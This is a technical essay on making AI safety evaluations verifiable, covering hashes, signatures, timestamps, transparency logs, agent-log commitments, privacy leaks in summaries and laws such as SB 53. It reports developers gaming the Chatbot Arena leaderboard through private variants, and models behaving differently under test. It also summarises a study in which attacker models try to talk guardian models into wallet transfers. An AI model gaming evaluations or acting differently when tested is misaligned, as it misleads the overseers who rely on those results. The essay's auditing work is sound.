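Private testing of this kind became a public dispute in 2025 over Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that used no hashes and wasn't specifically about safety. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of these contests between January and March 2025 and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had tested ten. Including the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks, Meta's total was 43. The site didn't require companies to publish the scores of variants they chose not to release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

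Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they couldn't measure what Meta gained. They argue from probability that it should have gained something. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of variant $k$, and the $N$ variants' scores come from the same distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1, \dots, \hat\beta_N)] > \mathbb{E}[\hat\beta_k]$$

whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary. They also ran an experiment. They submitted one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the site that the two entries were identical. The entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

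LMArena, which operates the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the confidence intervals of the identical entries overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that keeps the higher of two scores benefits from this noise. LMArena is more persuasive on the size of the effect, which it puts at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains, but these depend on how widely they assumed the variants' scores would differ. They also report the gains inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 for 20 in another. LMArena adds that the advantage shrinks to nothing as visitors vote on the released model, because the new votes are a fresh sample. When an evaluator runs and publishes a safety evaluation only once, there are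 no new data to correct the result in this way.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, say, three private variants at a time. LMArena rejected these suggestions, according to TechCrunch. In its first reply, LMArena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main issue, since a company could submit dozens of models and publish only the winner. Under its September 2025 policy, LMArena still lets companies test several variants and learn the results privately, but it marks a released model's score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in.

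Meta did not immediately respond when TechCrunch asked about the study. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that a few weeks earlier, a spokesperson had answered a related complaint, that the leaderboard version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the released one, by saying, "We experiment with all types of custom variants." Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His remark, which appears in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, was about Llama 4's benchmarks in general and doesn't establish what Meta gained from the 27 variants.

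LMArena hosted all of Meta's tests, so a party outside Meta had a record of every run, but LMArena kept the unreleased scores private under its own policy. An outside record-keeper is of little use to readers unless it has agreed in advance to publish what it sees, or at least the number of runs.

### What a signature adds

Anyone who handles an unsigned summary can edit it. The website's host, or a colleague who forwards the file, could change the refusal rate or replace the list of digests. A reader who finds two versions can't tell which one the evaluator issued. This also lets the evaluator dismiss a saved copy of an embarrassing early version as a forgery.

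If the evaluator signs the file, any edit makes the signature invalid, and a saved copy becomes good evidence of what the evaluator once claimed. The signature should cover the results, settings and digests together. If it covers only the digests, someone can attach the genuine digests to a false refusal rate. Readers also need to get the evaluator's public key from somewhere other than the summary page, because an intruder who can replace the summary can also replace a key printed beside it.

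An evaluator's signature shows who made a claim, but doesn't make the claim more likely to be true. The evaluator can sign invented transcripts as easily as real ones. It can also rewrite the transcripts later, compute new digests and sign a new summary. Both signatures will be valid, so only someone who kept the first summary can tell that the record changed.

Signatures also have a practical weakness. Brömme and Yavas (2026), in *snaproot*, describe their company's system for recording file hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. They distinguish proof that a file existed by a given time from proof that a particular key holder registered it. Only the first survives if the key holder loses the key. A signer who regrets a claim can also say that someone stole the key. An outside timestamp on the signature from before the alleged theft makes this harder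 to believe.

### Dating a record from outside

The order of events is often part of a safety claim. An evaluator may say that it tested a model before the developer released it, or that it wrote the manifest before the runs. The evaluator's own dates don't prove either claim, because it controls the file that contains them.

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) describes schemes meant to prevent people from backdating or forward-dating a document, even with the help of a corrupt timestamping service. In one scheme, the customer sends the service only a hash, and the service returns a certificate containing the time and a value computed from the certificates before it. To backdate a document, the service would have to insert a new certificate among old ones that other customers already hold.

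Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) explained that to show a document existed before some moment, its author must use it to cause an event others can observe, such as the appearance of its hash in a newspaper. To show that it was created after some moment, the author must include something nobody could have predicted earlier, such as that day's share prices. They also proposed combining many documents in a hash tree, so that publishing the root hash would date them all. Haber and Stornetta say in *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management* that the method's security depends on the hash function and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. Surety, the company they founded, printed such values in the *New York Times*, which libraries keep.

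An evaluator could guard against the suspicion that it had rehearsed by choosing its requests at random after publishing the manifest. It would wait for a public randomness service to issue a number, then use that number to select the requests from a large pool. Transcripts left over from a rehearsal would almost certainly contain the wrong requests. The evaluator could still repeat the test after learning the number, so it should also promise to publish the digests within a short time, ideally too short for a second run.

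RFC 3161, a technical specification from 2001, describes a simpler service in which the evaluator sends a digest to a timestamping authority and gets back a signed token containing the digest and the time. The authority doesn't see the transcripts or vouch for their contents. Anyone can check the token later with the authority's certificate. But the specification doesn't require authorities to link their tokens in a chain, so a dishonest or hacked authority could issue one with a false date and leave no trace. Brömme and Yavas cite DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates confirming the identity of websites. In 2011, intruders used its systems to issue hundreds of fraudulent certificates. An evaluator can reduce the risk by getting tokens from two or three unrelated authorities.

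OpenTimestamps dates records using the Bitcoin blockchain instead of relying on an authority. A server collects digests from many users, combines them in a hash tree and puts the root into a Bitcoin transaction. Each user keeps the sibling digests that connect their digest to the root. Brömme and Yavas put the wait for confirmation at about an hour, which is too long for the photographs their product dates but short enough for most evaluations. Someone would have to rewrite Bitcoin's public history to change the date afterwards.

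All these methods establish only the latest time a digest could have been made. A digest timestamped on 3 March could come from a transcript recorded that morning or the previous year.

The dates in a code repository are much weaker evidence, even though they look official. Evaluators often publish files through Git, a program that records each set of changes as a "commit" with a date. Git takes the date from the user's computer, and the user can set it to anything. Each commit also has an identifier, a hash that covers the date and the identifiers of earlier commits, so the history resembles Haber and Stornetta's chain. But the owner can rebuild the chain from any point, with new contents and old dates, and overwrite the public copy. Signing a commit doesn't help, because the signer also supplies the date. A copy that somebody else downloaded earlier would expose the change. The hosting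 company's record of when the files arrived might also expose it, if the company kept one and will share it.

### Logs with two histories

Timestamps don't prevent selective disclosure. Stevens and colleagues constructed twelve election predictions with the same MD5 digest. Even with a sound hash function, they could have timestamped twelve different digests and revealed only the prediction that named the winner. An evaluator could likewise timestamp the digests of 20 run transcripts and disclose only the run they preferred.

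A transparency log can expose this if evaluators have to enter every commitment publicly under their own names, because readers can then count the entries. The best-known example, Certificate Transparency, records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The operator keeps the entries in a hash tree and regularly signs the tree's root and the number of entries. It can use sibling digests to prove that an entry is in the tree, as an evaluator would for a transcript. It can also prove that the latest tree differs from an earlier one only by entries added at the end.

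A reader has to check both proofs against a root supplied by the operator. A dishonest operator can keep two trees, one with the evaluator's original summary and one with a replacement, and send an auditor the root of the first and a journalist the root of the second. Each receives valid proofs and sees a log that only grows. Engineers call this a split view. Neither person can detect it alone, but if they compare roots, they will find two different ones for the same number of entries, both signed by the operator, which proves that the operator cheated.

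Readers rarely compare the roots they receive, so some logs rely on outside organisations to do it for them. These log witnesses never see the runs or the transcripts. Each remembers the last root it approved, asks for proof that the new tree extends the old one, and signs the new root only if the proof is valid. Readers reject any root signed by fewer than $k$ of the $n$ witnesses. For readers to accept two conflicting roots, the roots must have at least $2k - n$ signers in common, and an honest witness won't sign both. With five witnesses, the operator therefore needs to corrupt only one if readers require three signatures, but three if they require four.

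An evaluator that runs its own log without witnesses gains very little, because it can replace a transcript and rebuild the entire log around it, as it could with a Git history. Brömme says that a log the operator controls may make some tampering evident but still requires readers to trust the operator. The open-source project halo-record, which arksher describes, chains records by hash and adds a checkpoint from an external witness. Brömme and Yavas prefer a public blockchain because it doesn't depend on a few designated log operators, though their company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

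### Lost files and refused openings

No cryptographic method can make an evaluator open a commitment. The evaluator may say that a disk failed, that its contract with the developer forbids disclosure, or that it had to delete personal data, and any of these may be true. The published digest still proves that the evaluator committed to something, but the auditor can't learn the contents from it.

The auditor can still calculate how much the missing files could change the refusal rate. Suppose the invented evaluator can't produce 40 of its 1,024 transcripts, all 40 were labelled as refusals, and the other labels are correct. If the model actually complied in all 40, it refused 856 requests, or 83.6%. The true rate is therefore between 83.6% and the published 87.5%.

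An evaluator can guard against loss by leaving an encrypted copy with someone else. That person should receive the unencrypted files, check them against the published digests, and encrypt them personally. Otherwise the evaluator could deposit an encrypted file of nonsense, and nobody would find out until an auditor needed it.

### Regular commitments to agents' logs

AI companies now run large numbers of agents for their own work, and after an incident they may need to convince outsiders that a log is genuine. *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills*, a thread of short posts on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a company could publish hashes of its agents' logs almost as soon as the logs are created. If the company later had to disclose a suspicious log, the early hash would show that it hadn't written the log in response to the scandal.

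The writer stopped short of recommending this and recognized that it wouldn't settle the matter, because critics could accuse the company of "patiently seeding a false trajectory", meaning inventing the log in advance. The writer thought the company would have to announce the practice beforehand and let a third party verify that its logging system worked as described.

The writer worried mainly about what the hashes would reveal. With one hash per log, competitors could count how many agents the company runs and watch the number grow. A dip at night or at weekends would suggest how closely human employees supervise the work. Attackers might also target the hashes if the hash function eventually failed. This danger seems small if the company uses nonces. A 32-byte digest can't contain a long transcript, and with a 256-bit nonce, an attacker with unlimited computing power could find a matching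 nonce for most wrong guesses, so a match wouldn't prove a guess right.

Others in the thread replied that the company could hide the volume, for example by publishing hashes of random strings among the real ones. This works only if the total stays constant. If the company adds a thousand dummy hashes an hour to whatever its agents produce, the nightly dip is still visible.

The other suggestion, which a commenter worked out with ChatGPT, was to publish one signed commitment to the entire log every 50 milliseconds, whether or not anything had happened. After an incident, the company would reveal the relevant entries with a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that they belong to the committed log and that the company has only ever added to it, without disclosing anything else. The 1.7 million commitments a day would total about 55 megabytes at 32 bytes each, before signatures, which is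 easy to publish. Producing the proofs could be much harder, and the thread contains no working design. Each commitment would also need a fresh nonce, because otherwise the value would stay the same whenever the agents were idle, and anyone watching could see when they stopped.

Dummy hashes also make it harder for an auditor to check whether the company has disclosed every log. The company could claim that a hash it does not want to open is a dummy. To rule this out, the company would have to keep the random string behind every dummy and reveal those strings to the auditor too.

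## Which fields a public summary exposes

The useful fields in a public summary often reveal information the evaluator wants to keep private. Exact counts, for example, let a reader redo the arithmetic but may also help a rival recognise a model that the evaluator left unnamed. Five formats published in 2026 handle this trade-off differently. One is the data file of a finished study, and the other four are proposals for recording how people test or use AI systems.

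### Counts in the wallet-guardian study

Alonso, in *When LLMs Guard a Wallet* (2026), tested whether language models would protect a simulated cryptocurrency wallet. One model, the guardian, was told never to transfer anything out of the wallet. Another, the attacker, had up to 25 attempts to persuade the guardian to make a transfer, with at most 200 words per message. Alonso paired each of 25 guardians with each of 25 attackers three times, giving 1,875 trials.

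The summary counts the trials by outcome. In 703 the guardian resisted, in 106 it tried to make a transfer, and in 1,021 it set a flag in its own reply to report unsafe intent. Another 41 trials ended in software errors and 4 were incomplete, which brings the count to the expected total of 1,875.

A field called `compromiseRate` combines the transfer attempts with the flags and is 60.1%. A reader could mistake this for the share of trials in which the guardian tried to give the money away, which was only 5.7%. The simulator's fixed rules blocked all of those attempts. Crow Tech's *LLM Wallet Guard Study Public Data Notes* say the company kept the old field name for compatibility, and warn against reading it as a transfer rate. About 91% of the "compromised" trials rest on the guardian's judgment of itself, and those judgments may partly reflect trouble with the required output format.

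The study handles missing trials better. The summary has a cell for each of the 625 pairs, and each cell should contain three trials, so a reader would notice if Alonso had dropped an unfavourable one. He also reports the 41 errors separately from their reruns, which raise the combined rate to 61.2%. But the summary can't show whether anyone ran the whole experiment earlier and discarded the results.

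Crow Tech also published a schema, a file that lists the fields the summary must have and the type of value each can hold. It requires 21 sections and has no field for a transcript digest or a signature. A summary with an extra field would fail validation. The company derived the schema from the finished summary, which reported that 100% of transfers were blocked. As a result, the schema accepts only 0 or 1 for that share, and a summary reporting 99% would be invalid.

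The hashes elsewhere in the release cover the public files. The study page shows the first 12 characters of each file's SHA-256 digest, and Crow Tech's *When LLMs Guard a Wallet Data Release* says that a separate list contains the hashes. Twelve hexadecimal characters are 48 bits, so creating two versions of a file with the same 12 characters would take about 17 million attempts, or a fraction of a second. A reader should therefore save the full digests. The page also links to a public archive of the raw data but shows no digest for it, so a reader who didn't keep a copy couldn't tell from the page whether the archive's contents had changed. Neither the page nor the schema mentions a signature.

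### Four formats for recording runs

In *EIO-Agents*, Bousetouane (2026) proposes a record for evaluations of AI agents with 14 sections, including the evidence, the conclusions drawn from it, the scores and a recommendation of PASS, REVIEW or BLOCK. He works for ProofAgent.ai, which makes evaluation software. The record's digest is the SHA-256 hash of its canonical form.

A reader with only the record can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it lists. In one demonstration, Bousetouane changed the recommendation for a loan-assessment agent from BLOCK to PASS, and three checks failed, two of which need only the record. An auditor who also has the underlying evidence can rebuild the record from it and compare the digests. Neither procedure shows that the evidence came from a real run.

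The format stores the arguments of an agent's tool calls as digests, though it prints short excerpts of the evidence after software removes text that matches certain patterns. This filtering should work for e-mail addresses, but instructions for making a weapon have no standard pattern, so an evaluator of dangerous capabilities would need to leave out the excerpts or have a person review them.

*RER Run Artifact Format* (Cardillo, 2026) describes the only one of the five formats that already has signatures. RER stands for Run Envelope Runtime. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the organisation that develops internet standards, and expires on 14 December 2026. Each record contains an "envelope" listing the models and tools the run may use, followed by a log of events such as model or tool calls. Each event has a type, a time, a hash of its contents and the hash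 of the previous event. The software that conducted the run signs the result with Ed25519, a common signature method.

To keep an event's contents private, the evaluator deletes them and leaves their hash. The signature remains valid because it covers the hash, so an evaluator can give an auditor the full record and publish a redacted copy with the same signature. Anyone who forwards the record can also delete contents, though, and the record won't show who did it. (This applies to records distributed alone. When the evaluator packages a record with other files, a further hash covers the contents too, so each redacted version needs a new signature.)

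A record with all its contents removed still passes all seven of the draft's checks. Cardillo acknowledges this and says that readers who don't trust the operator need unredacted events. Safety evaluators often can't publish those, so their readers get a signed outline of each run and have to rely on an auditor for the rest.

The Evaluation Context Protocol is a common way for agents to report to testing software. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) describes a result with the agent's answer, its tool calls, optional logs and a field called `evaluation_context`, which is meant for an explanation that the agent can safely show an evaluator. But several of the adapters that connect existing agents to the protocol fill this field with the model's captured reasoning. An evaluator who trusted the field's description and published its contents could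 reveal reasoning that the developer wanted to protect.

The protocol's records of tool calls include each tool's name and arguments but omit what the tool returned, so an auditor may not be able to tell from the reported result alone why the agent acted as it did. The reports are also unsigned, and Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that anyone handling them could edit them. They plan to add hashes of the test plan, the agent's version and the model's name, along with signed attestations.

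The fifth format comes from scientific writing. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, used a language model to help draft a literature review and summarised its role on an "inspection card". The card gives the model family, the sampling settings, a SHA-256 digest of the input files and a description of the human checks. They replaced the transcripts and timestamps in their log with hashes to stay anonymous during double-blind review.

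The card identifies the model only as "LLaMA 3.1 (8B parameter family)". This would be too vague for a safety evaluation because two versions of one model can behave differently.

### What each field tells a reader

| Fields | Examples | What a reader can check | What they may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and evaluator | Alonso names himself and all the models; Binkyte and colleagues give a model family | Whether the tested version is the one on sale, if the summary gives an exact version | An unreleased model, or a confidential client |
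| Configuration | Sampling settings; limits on attempts; permitted tools | Whether the conditions suit the claim, and sometimes whether a rerun gives similar results | Disabled safeguards, private tools, or settings that help an outsider guess a transcript |
| Test set | A grid of 625 pairs; a digest of the input files | Whether the number of results fits the design | Private questions, or their reuse in another test |
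| Counts and scores | Outcomes for each model and pair | Whether totals and percentages agree | The identity of an unnamed model, or the result of a single run |
| Judge | Code, a person or a language model, which Bousetouane records for each conclusion | Whether the tested model marked its own work | Scoring rules that a developer could exploit |
| Digests | Hashes of public files, tool arguments or deleted contents | Little, without the files | The contents, if guessable, or a link to another record |
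| Dates | Times to the second for the study; to the millisecond for Cardillo's example event | Whether the dates fit the model's release and any outside timestamp | Working hours, the length of answers, or the account that ran the test |
| Limitations | A fixed list of 48 possible gaps in Bousetouane's format | Whether the headline claims too much | Weaknesses that nobody has fixed |
| Signature | Only in Cardillo's format | Which key signed the file, and whether anyone has changed what the signature covers | Other records signed with the same key |

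Most public summaries include too little about the judge. In three example evaluations, Bousetouane used a panel of language models to decide questions that ordinary code could not. In 77 of the panel's decisions, the models cited no acceptable evidence. In 70 of those, the only support was a quotation that didn't appear in any source. His format records these decisions as evaluator failures and leaves them out of the agent's score. Readers would have no reason to suspect these failures if a summary said only "scored by a panel of three models".

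Readers also can't learn much about a judge's accuracy from its name. Wattamwar and colleagues want a test plan to state which human-labelled examples an evaluator used to calibrate the judge, how well the judge agreed with people, and when the evaluator last checked. An evaluator can publish the level of agreement without publishing any transcripts.

### Scores as fingerprints

Evaluators sometimes hide a model's name, as AISI did in its study of cybersecurity transcripts, but detailed scores can reveal which model was tested. The invented evaluator's total refusal count could be any of 1,025 numbers, from 0 to 1,024, and several models might have similar totals. If the evaluator published a count for each of eight categories of 128 requests, there would be about 77 quadrillion possible combinations. Most are implausible, and with random sampling each count would typically vary by three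 or four between tests. But an outsider with the same requests could run them on a dozen likely models and see which one's counts are closest to the published ones.

A developer may not even need to run the test. If it has already published the same eight figures for a named model, or obtained them privately, it can look for a match. Distinctive wording also reveals which model was tested. AISI quoted the sentence model B4 kept using to refuse, and anyone could look for a model that refuses in those words.

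A rounded rate still reveals the exact count when the total is small. Each guardian in *When LLMs Guard a Wallet* faced 75 trials, so one with a resilience rate of 98.7% must have held out in exactly 74. With 1,024 requests, a rate rounded to the nearest five percentage points covers about 51 possible counts. Rounding this coarsely hides more about the count, but it also prevents readers from checking the evaluator's arithmetic. An evaluator can publish the rounded figure and put the exact count in a file that it commits to and later shows an auditor.

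Two releases can reveal more together than either does alone. Suppose the invented evaluator withdraws one request at the developer's insistence and publishes a new result. If it reports 895 refusals out of 1,023, the model refused the withdrawn request. If it reports 896, the model complied, and the developer may have wanted to hide an embarrassing answer. Even rates rounded to one decimal place distinguish the two cases, at 87.5% and 87.6%.

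Alonso's figures allow the same subtraction. The first set of trials included 106 attempted transfers, and the total after he reran the errors was 107, so one of the 41 reruns ended in an attempted transfer. He publishes the reruns anyway. An evaluator who wanted to keep individual results private would have to avoid publishing overlapping totals, or round them coarsely enough to hide the difference.

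### Digests that link two records

Identical files have identical digests, so a bare hash can connect two records even when nobody can guess the content that was hashed. Suppose an evaluator tests models from two developers with the same private system prompt and publishes the prompt's hash each time. Readers can see that both tests used the same prompt. The first developer may also find the prompt in its own server logs, hash it, and find the same hash in the report on its competitor's model. It then knows which test its competitor faced and can prepare its next model for that test.

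A digest can also identify anonymous authors. The digest on Binkyte and colleagues' inspection card is computed from notes that people wrote. If researchers submitted such a card anonymously but had already posted the same notes under their own names, a reviewer could hash the posted notes, match the result to the card's digest, and identify the researchers.

Cardillo's format hashes an event's contents without adding a nonce, so identical contents produce identical hashes in every record. Some events may contain a tool call identifier, which has the same effect as a nonce if the software generates a long random one each time. However, the draft makes these identifiers optional and doesn't say how to generate them.

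Signatures can also link records, because each RER record includes a hash of the signer's public key, which is the same in every record signed with that key. This is useful when the evaluator wants recognition for its work, but if its clients are confidential, it connects all of their reports, and one client's announcement could identify the evaluator in the others. Using a separate key for each client would avoid this, though readers would then need a trustworthy way to find out who owns each key.

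Readers sometimes need to know whether two reports used the same test set, because a claim that a new model is safer than an old one means little if the evaluator changed the questions. The evaluator can show that the questions were the same by publishing the same commitment to the test set in both reports. Including a secret nonce in the commitment prevents anyone else from testing guesses about the questions.

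### What timestamps give away

A timestamp such as 23:47:12.318+02:00 shows that someone was probably working late, and the "+02:00" narrows down where. Twenty such timestamps from an anonymous team would show its usual working day. Reviewers could also compare them with public activity, such as changes to a code repository. Hashing each timestamp separately gives little protection, because an outsider can quickly guess the original value.

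If a public summary gives a run's start time, the developer can check its log of requests to the model and find the account the evaluator used. This doesn't matter if the developer set up that account for the evaluator. But an evaluator might use an ordinary customer account to make sure the developer isn't giving it a model that behaves differently during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did. A precise timestamp could expose that account and compromise the next test.

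Timestamps can also reveal what a redacted transcript contains. Cardillo's format records when the software called the model and when the model answered, and an evaluator can't remove these times without breaking the chain of hashes. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, a 20-token refusal takes 0.2 seconds and a detailed 800-token answer takes 8 seconds. An outsider could use these times to sort most runs into refusals and compliant answers. The event types are also visible, and one of them shows that a security policy blocked the model from doing something. The draft's section on side channels covers only the time a verifier takes to compare hashes, not the time the model takes to answer.

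Wattamwar and colleagues want to add the duration and cost of each tool call to their protocol, because these show how efficiently an agent works. An evaluator could publish averages over many runs and share the individual figures only with the auditor.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. If it does, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

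This rule suits a report with passages the developer has blacked out. It applies less clearly to transcripts that never appeared in the report, because a developer could argue that it hasn't redacted them and so has no duty under the rule to keep them. The law also doesn't require digests, so a regulator that asked for the unredacted information in the fourth year would have no published digest to check it against.

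The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers send the regulator, the EU's AI Office, a full report on each model with systemic risk. The report explains how they scored their evaluations and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. Developers also publish a summarised version if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. They can remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They must keep their documentation for at least ten years after putting the model on the market.

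Five samples make a poor statistical check. If 5% of the labels were wrong, five random transcripts would include a mislabeled one only 23% of the time. The developer also draws the samples itself, and the Code doesn't require it to commit to the full set beforehand. If the developer published a root hash of all its transcripts first, the AI Office could choose which ones to see and check that they belonged to the original set.

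California and the EU both allow short public summaries, and neither requires fields that connect a summary to the withheld evidence. An evaluator that voluntarily adds digests should keep the nonces for as long as it keeps the transcripts.

### The same test, summarised twice

The invented evaluator might first publish something like this, with problems noted after the # signs:

```
evaluator:    an independent lab         # no name or public key
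model:        Model A, latest version    # "latest" will change
settings:     temperature 0              # same answer each time
requests:     public list, in order      # shows which digest is which
refusal rate: 87.5%                      # no counts, no definition
judge:        automated                  # which model? how accurate?
transcripts:  1,024 bare digests         # outsiders can test guesses
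verdicts:     1,024 bare digests         # three guesses reveal each one
finished:     2026-09-11T23:47:12+02:00  # shows time zone and hours
limitations:  none known
signature:    none
```

This summary doesn't give readers enough detail to tell which version of the model the evaluator tested or what counted as a refusal. It also exposes too much, because anyone can work out the verdict on every request and so find the ones the model answered. The "Temperature 0" setting turns off random sampling, which makes the transcript digests easier to attack.

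A repaired version could look like this:

```
evaluator:    Example Evaluations Ltd; public key on a separate site
model:        Model A, build 4.2.1, developer's API, safeguards on
settings:     temperature 0, no system prompt
requests:     public list, version 3; 1,024 requests, one run each
manifest:     1,074 runs (50 rehearsal, 1,024 test)
              root published and timestamped 1 September 2026
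counts:       refused throughout 700, evaded 90,
              objected then helped 106, complied 128, errors 0
headline:     refused or evaded 790 of 1,024 (77.1%)
judge:        Model B, build 2.0; matched human labels in 94 of 100 runs
transcripts:  one root over 1,074 commitments, a new nonce for each
tested:       week of 7 September 2026
withheld:     model outputs, for public safety
retention:    transcripts and nonces until the end of 2036
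limitations:  English only; one message per run; no repeated attempts
signature:    Ed25519, covering every line above
timestamp:    15 September 2026, from two outside authorities
```

The settings and the list of requests are still public because readers need them to repeat the test, but the nonces now prevent anyone from checking a guessed transcript against its hash. Anyone who can run the test can compare the refusal rate they get with the published one, which is a better check than a list of hashes allows.

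The headline rate has fallen from 87.5% to 77.1% because it leaves out the 106 runs in which the model objected and then helped. Readers who prefer another definition can calculate their own rate from the four counts. The model is named, so the exact totals don't expose its identity. The evaluator has left out the results for individual requests.

The line about the judge gives readers some idea of how far to trust those counts. With 1,024 requests, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The judge disagreed with people in 6 of 100 runs, so it may have mislabelled around 60 of the 1,024. If all those errors went in one direction, they would move the headline figure by about six points.

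The repaired summary still gives attackers one useful fact, that the model objected and then helped in 106 runs. An initial objection therefore doesn't always mean that the model will withhold the answer. Removing that count would bring back the misleading headline. The evaluator could instead give the developer time to fix the problem by showing them the result and agreeing on a publication date, as security researchers do with software flaws.

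## Controlled tests of evaluation records

The repaired summary names the judge that sorted its 1,024 answers. But if the evaluator has lost the instructions it gave that judge, an auditor can't check how the evaluator arrived at 77.1%, even with every transcript and matching digests. Researchers have begun to test whether a record contains enough to recompute a claim, and whether a verifier would notice a missing run.

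### Sufficiency and coverage

*ClaimReceipt*, published in September 2026 by two researchers at the company Blossom AI, calls these two properties sufficiency and coverage. Take any two possible runs, $x$ and $y$. Write $c(x)$ for the true answer to some claim about run $x$, and $R(x)$ for the evidence that the record keeps of it. The record is sufficient for the claim if, for every such pair,

$$c(x) \neq c(y) \implies R(x) \neq R(y).$$

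A record is enough to answer a question about a run only if any two runs with the same record have the same answer. Suppose the invented evaluator had kept only each run's label. A run in which the model refused throughout and one in which it objected and then helped would both have the label "refused". The labels would be enough to recompute the published 87.5%, but no later analysis of them could show how often the model withheld its help.

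Coverage is a property of the whole set of records, because no single transcript can show that another is missing. In *ClaimReceipt*, the evaluator signs a manifest of the planned runs and then issues a signed ticket for each run before it starts. Every ticket must have a final record, even if the run fails. The verifier checks each claim separately and returns "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive".

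### Twelve claims about hotel sales

The researchers tested the format on a simulated marketplace in which AI agents buy and sell hotel rooms. If a buyer privately values a room and its extras at $V$, could get a benefit of $o$ elsewhere, and pays a price $p$ for something that costs the seller $C$, then

$$\text{buyer surplus} = V - p - o, \qquad \text{seller profit} = p - C.$$

For example, a buyer might pay 150 for a room when they could get a benefit of 20 elsewhere. Their surplus is 10 if the room is worth 180 to them and 130 if it is worth 300. The two agents might exchange the same messages in either case, so the transcript doesn't determine the surplus.

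The format covers 12 claims. Six are economic, such as whether the sale went through and how much each side gained. Two concern whether the guardrails (rules restricting the agents) operated as declared. The other four concern the experiment as a whole, such as whether the groups being compared differed only in their guardrails. The researchers worked out how many of the 12 claims each kind of record determines.

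| Record | Claims determined | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome figures alone | 0 of 12 | The inputs to the calculations |
| Transcript and outcome | 0 of 12 | Private values, decision rules, the experiment's protocol and the full set of runs |
| Generic signed receipt | 0 of 12 | The data that each claim depends on |
| Opened transaction receipt | 6 of 12 | Evidence about the guardrails and the experiment as a whole |
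| Full *ClaimReceipt* record | 12 of 12 | Nothing, for these 12 claims |

The score of zero for transcripts is harsh, since a transcript usually shows whether a sale went through. But under the researchers' definition, the verifier must work out from the buyer's private values that the buyer should have accepted. An auditor willing to trust the recorded decision could learn more from a transcript than the zero implies.

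The full score is also unsurprising, because the researchers chose the claims and then designed a record containing everything those claims need. When they removed each of the record's 13 groups of fields in turn, each removal made at least one claim impossible to determine. This confirms that the verifier doesn't fall back on a stored answer when the supporting evidence is missing.

The full record includes the public receipt and an encrypted file for the auditor. The file contains the buyer's private values, all messages in order, every attempt (including retries), and the offers before and after the software processed them. It also contains the nonces that open the receipt's commitments to the private values.

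### Checking 1,392 past records

The researchers then ran the verifier on 1,392 records from six earlier experiments. In 600 of them, scripted sellers had made the offers, and the verifier reproduced each sale from the start. For the other 792, which came from experiments with language models, the verifier started from the recorded offer and recomputed everything after it, without using a model to generate the text again. All 1,392 recomputed results matched the stored ones exactly.

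The verifier also reproduced all five judgments that the same two researchers had made by hand in an earlier audit. Two of them concerned problems that comparing digests would not have revealed. In one experiment, the guarded and unguarded groups had used different formats for their offers and different rules for choosing among them. The verifier marked the comparison invalid because either the guardrails or the formats could have caused the difference. In another experiment, guardrails appeared to have an average benefit of 37.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the verifier returned "inconclusive".

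Five judgments are too few to show much, especially when the same people wrote the verifier. The researchers acknowledge that a program giving one fixed answer for each type of claim could have matched all five. They added two artificial cases that should pass, and the verifier passed both. They also wrote the manifests for the six experiments after the runs, so these records couldn't test coverage.

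### Eleven planted faults

Next, the researchers planted 11 faults in the records, and the verifier gave the expected verdict on all 11. One record listed a guardrail action but contained no trace of it. Others used a different version of the scoring software, lacked a final record or reported only selected results. In one of the harder cases, a retry hid an earlier attempt. The verifier flagged that record but accepted a similar one in which the evaluator had properly kept the retry.

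The verifier also raised no false alarms on eight harmless variations, including a second delivery of the same record and differences in spacing and JSON field order, which canonical form removes.

The researchers describe these results as a check that the software follows its specification, not as an estimate of how many real faults it would catch. The sample would also be too small for such an estimate. Even if the 11 faults were a random sample of real ones, detecting all of them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true detection rate as low as 76%. Eight variations without a false alarm would be consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 31%.

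### Thirty runs with a manifest

To test coverage, the researchers signed a manifest for 30 new runs, one with guardrails and one without for each of 15 buyers. A small language model, Qwen2.5-Instruct 3B, played the agents. Of the 30 proposed sales, 24 went through and the buyers rejected six. The researchers then gave the verifier the complete evidence, the evidence without one final record, and the evidence without any of the private openings.

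| Check | Complete evidence | One final record withheld | All private openings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the 30 runs | Pass | Inconclusive | Pass |
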